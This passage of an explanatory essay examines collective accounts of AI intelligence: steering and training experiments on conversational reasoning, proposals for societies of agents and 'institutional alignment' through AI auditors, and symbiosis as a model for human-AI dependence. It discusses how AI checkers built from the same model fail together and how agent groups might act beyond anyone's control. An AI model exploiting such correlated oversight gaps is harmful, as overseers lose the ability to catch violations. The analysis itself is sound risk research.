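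This shows that something connected with surprise helps the model reason, but it doesn't show that a society is what helps. Amplifying a randomly chosen conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about four points more than amplifying one unrelated to conversation. With the surprise pattern amplified, the model also checked its results almost six more times per puzzle. A person working alone may well say "wait, that can't be right," so this behavior need not involve a society. However, the researchers attribute only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits, so most of it still needs explaining.

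Kim and colleagues' training experiments give the collective view more support. The researchers rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format, and it began to question and contradict itself more as its accuracy rose from near zero to 58%. Another small model reached 40% accuracy after early training on dialogues, compared with about 18% at the same stage after early training on monologues. The first model eventually caught up without early training on dialogues, but it did so by taking up conversational habits of its own. Kim and colleagues do not take sides on whether such a model is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group.

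### Societies of agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply the same idea to the history of intelligence, arguing that earlier leaps came from new forms of social organisation, not better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, and the system was in that sense more intelligent than the scribe. They therefore expect AI to grow "like a city", as billions of people work with an even larger number of AI agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results.

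One of their early examples is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, but it is a doubtful one. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls its contents "uniquely messy" and warns that people posing as agents could have been behind a popular paper on another such site.

The 10,000 or so agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem are a better example. They fit the collective view, but it matters whether they built on each other's work. Suppose each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving the problem alone. The chance that at least one would succeed is then

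1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

even if they never communicated. To measure how much the society contributed, somebody would have to run the same agents separately. And since most of OpenAI's October results needed only one agent, a society is evidently not always necessary.

Evans and colleagues also propose a different approach to safety, which they call "institutional alignment". Developers usually align a model by having people rate its answers, which the three researchers compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents. A court works because the roles of judge, lawyer and juror are well defined, whoever fills them. Similarly, an AI system in a labour department could audit a company's hiring software, and courts could use another to check the government's.

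Like any defence in depth, such checks work only if the checkers fail independently. Two auditors that are copies of the same model may miss the same violations. Using models from different companies would help less than one might hope, because Kelly and colleagues found that such models often get the same questions wrong.

Evans and colleagues think that policies against a single superintelligence aim to prevent something that may never exist. Even if they are right about the form AI will take, a society of agents could be just as dangerous. Evans and colleagues write that a corporation acts with an agency that none of its members fully controls, and researchers who study multi-agent risk fear that groups of machines will act the same way.

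### Would a merger protect people?

On 17 and 18 September 2026, a working group at the Santa Fe Institute discussed symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms combine into a new one. The institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* presents this as an alternative to seeing AI as either a master or a servant. Evans said that AI might in some sense become "part of us". He expects the idea to refresh "increasingly stale perspectives on understanding and regulating AI", and the institute suggests that it could lead researchers to rethink AI safety. The group has not yet published its planned position paper, so any benefit to safety is still only hoped for.

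Google paid for part of the meeting. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and Bratton organised it with Alice Guan of Google, and all three have Google affiliations on their 2026 paper. A company that sells AI has an interest in people thinking of AI as a partner. That does not make the idea wrong, but it would be better if researchers without that interest tested the claims about safety.

In biology, symbiosis only means living together, and it includes parasitism. Even when both sides benefit, the stronger one may look after the weaker one only while the weaker one is useful. Soybeans, for instance, feed bacteria in their roots in exchange for nitrogen. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues surrounded some of these bacteria with air that had almost no nitrogen, so they had almost none to give. Those bacteria reproduced only about half as well as the others, apparently because the plant cut their oxygen supply.

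A shared fate protects a partner best. Suppose a microbe can leave 20% more offspring by exploiting its host, but has a 30% chance of killing the host and dying with it. Exploitation then leaves it with fewer offspring on average, because 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. If the microbe can escape to a new host half the time, its risk of dying falls to 15%, and exploitation leaves it with slightly more, because 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02. A mitochondrion cannot leave, and it reaches the next generation only if its host reproduces. An AI model is much more like the microbe that can escape, since its owner can run it in another data centre for other customers. AI does depend on people as a whole at present, but automation would remove that dependence.

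Mitochondria succeeded in one respect, because almost every complex cell has them, but they lost their independence in the process. People who let a machine take over a skill until they can no longer manage without it are in a similar position. This is Krakauer's worry about competitive tools on a larger scale. They might live comfortably for a long time, but they would depend on remaining necessary to their partner, or on rules that they might no longer have the power to enforce.
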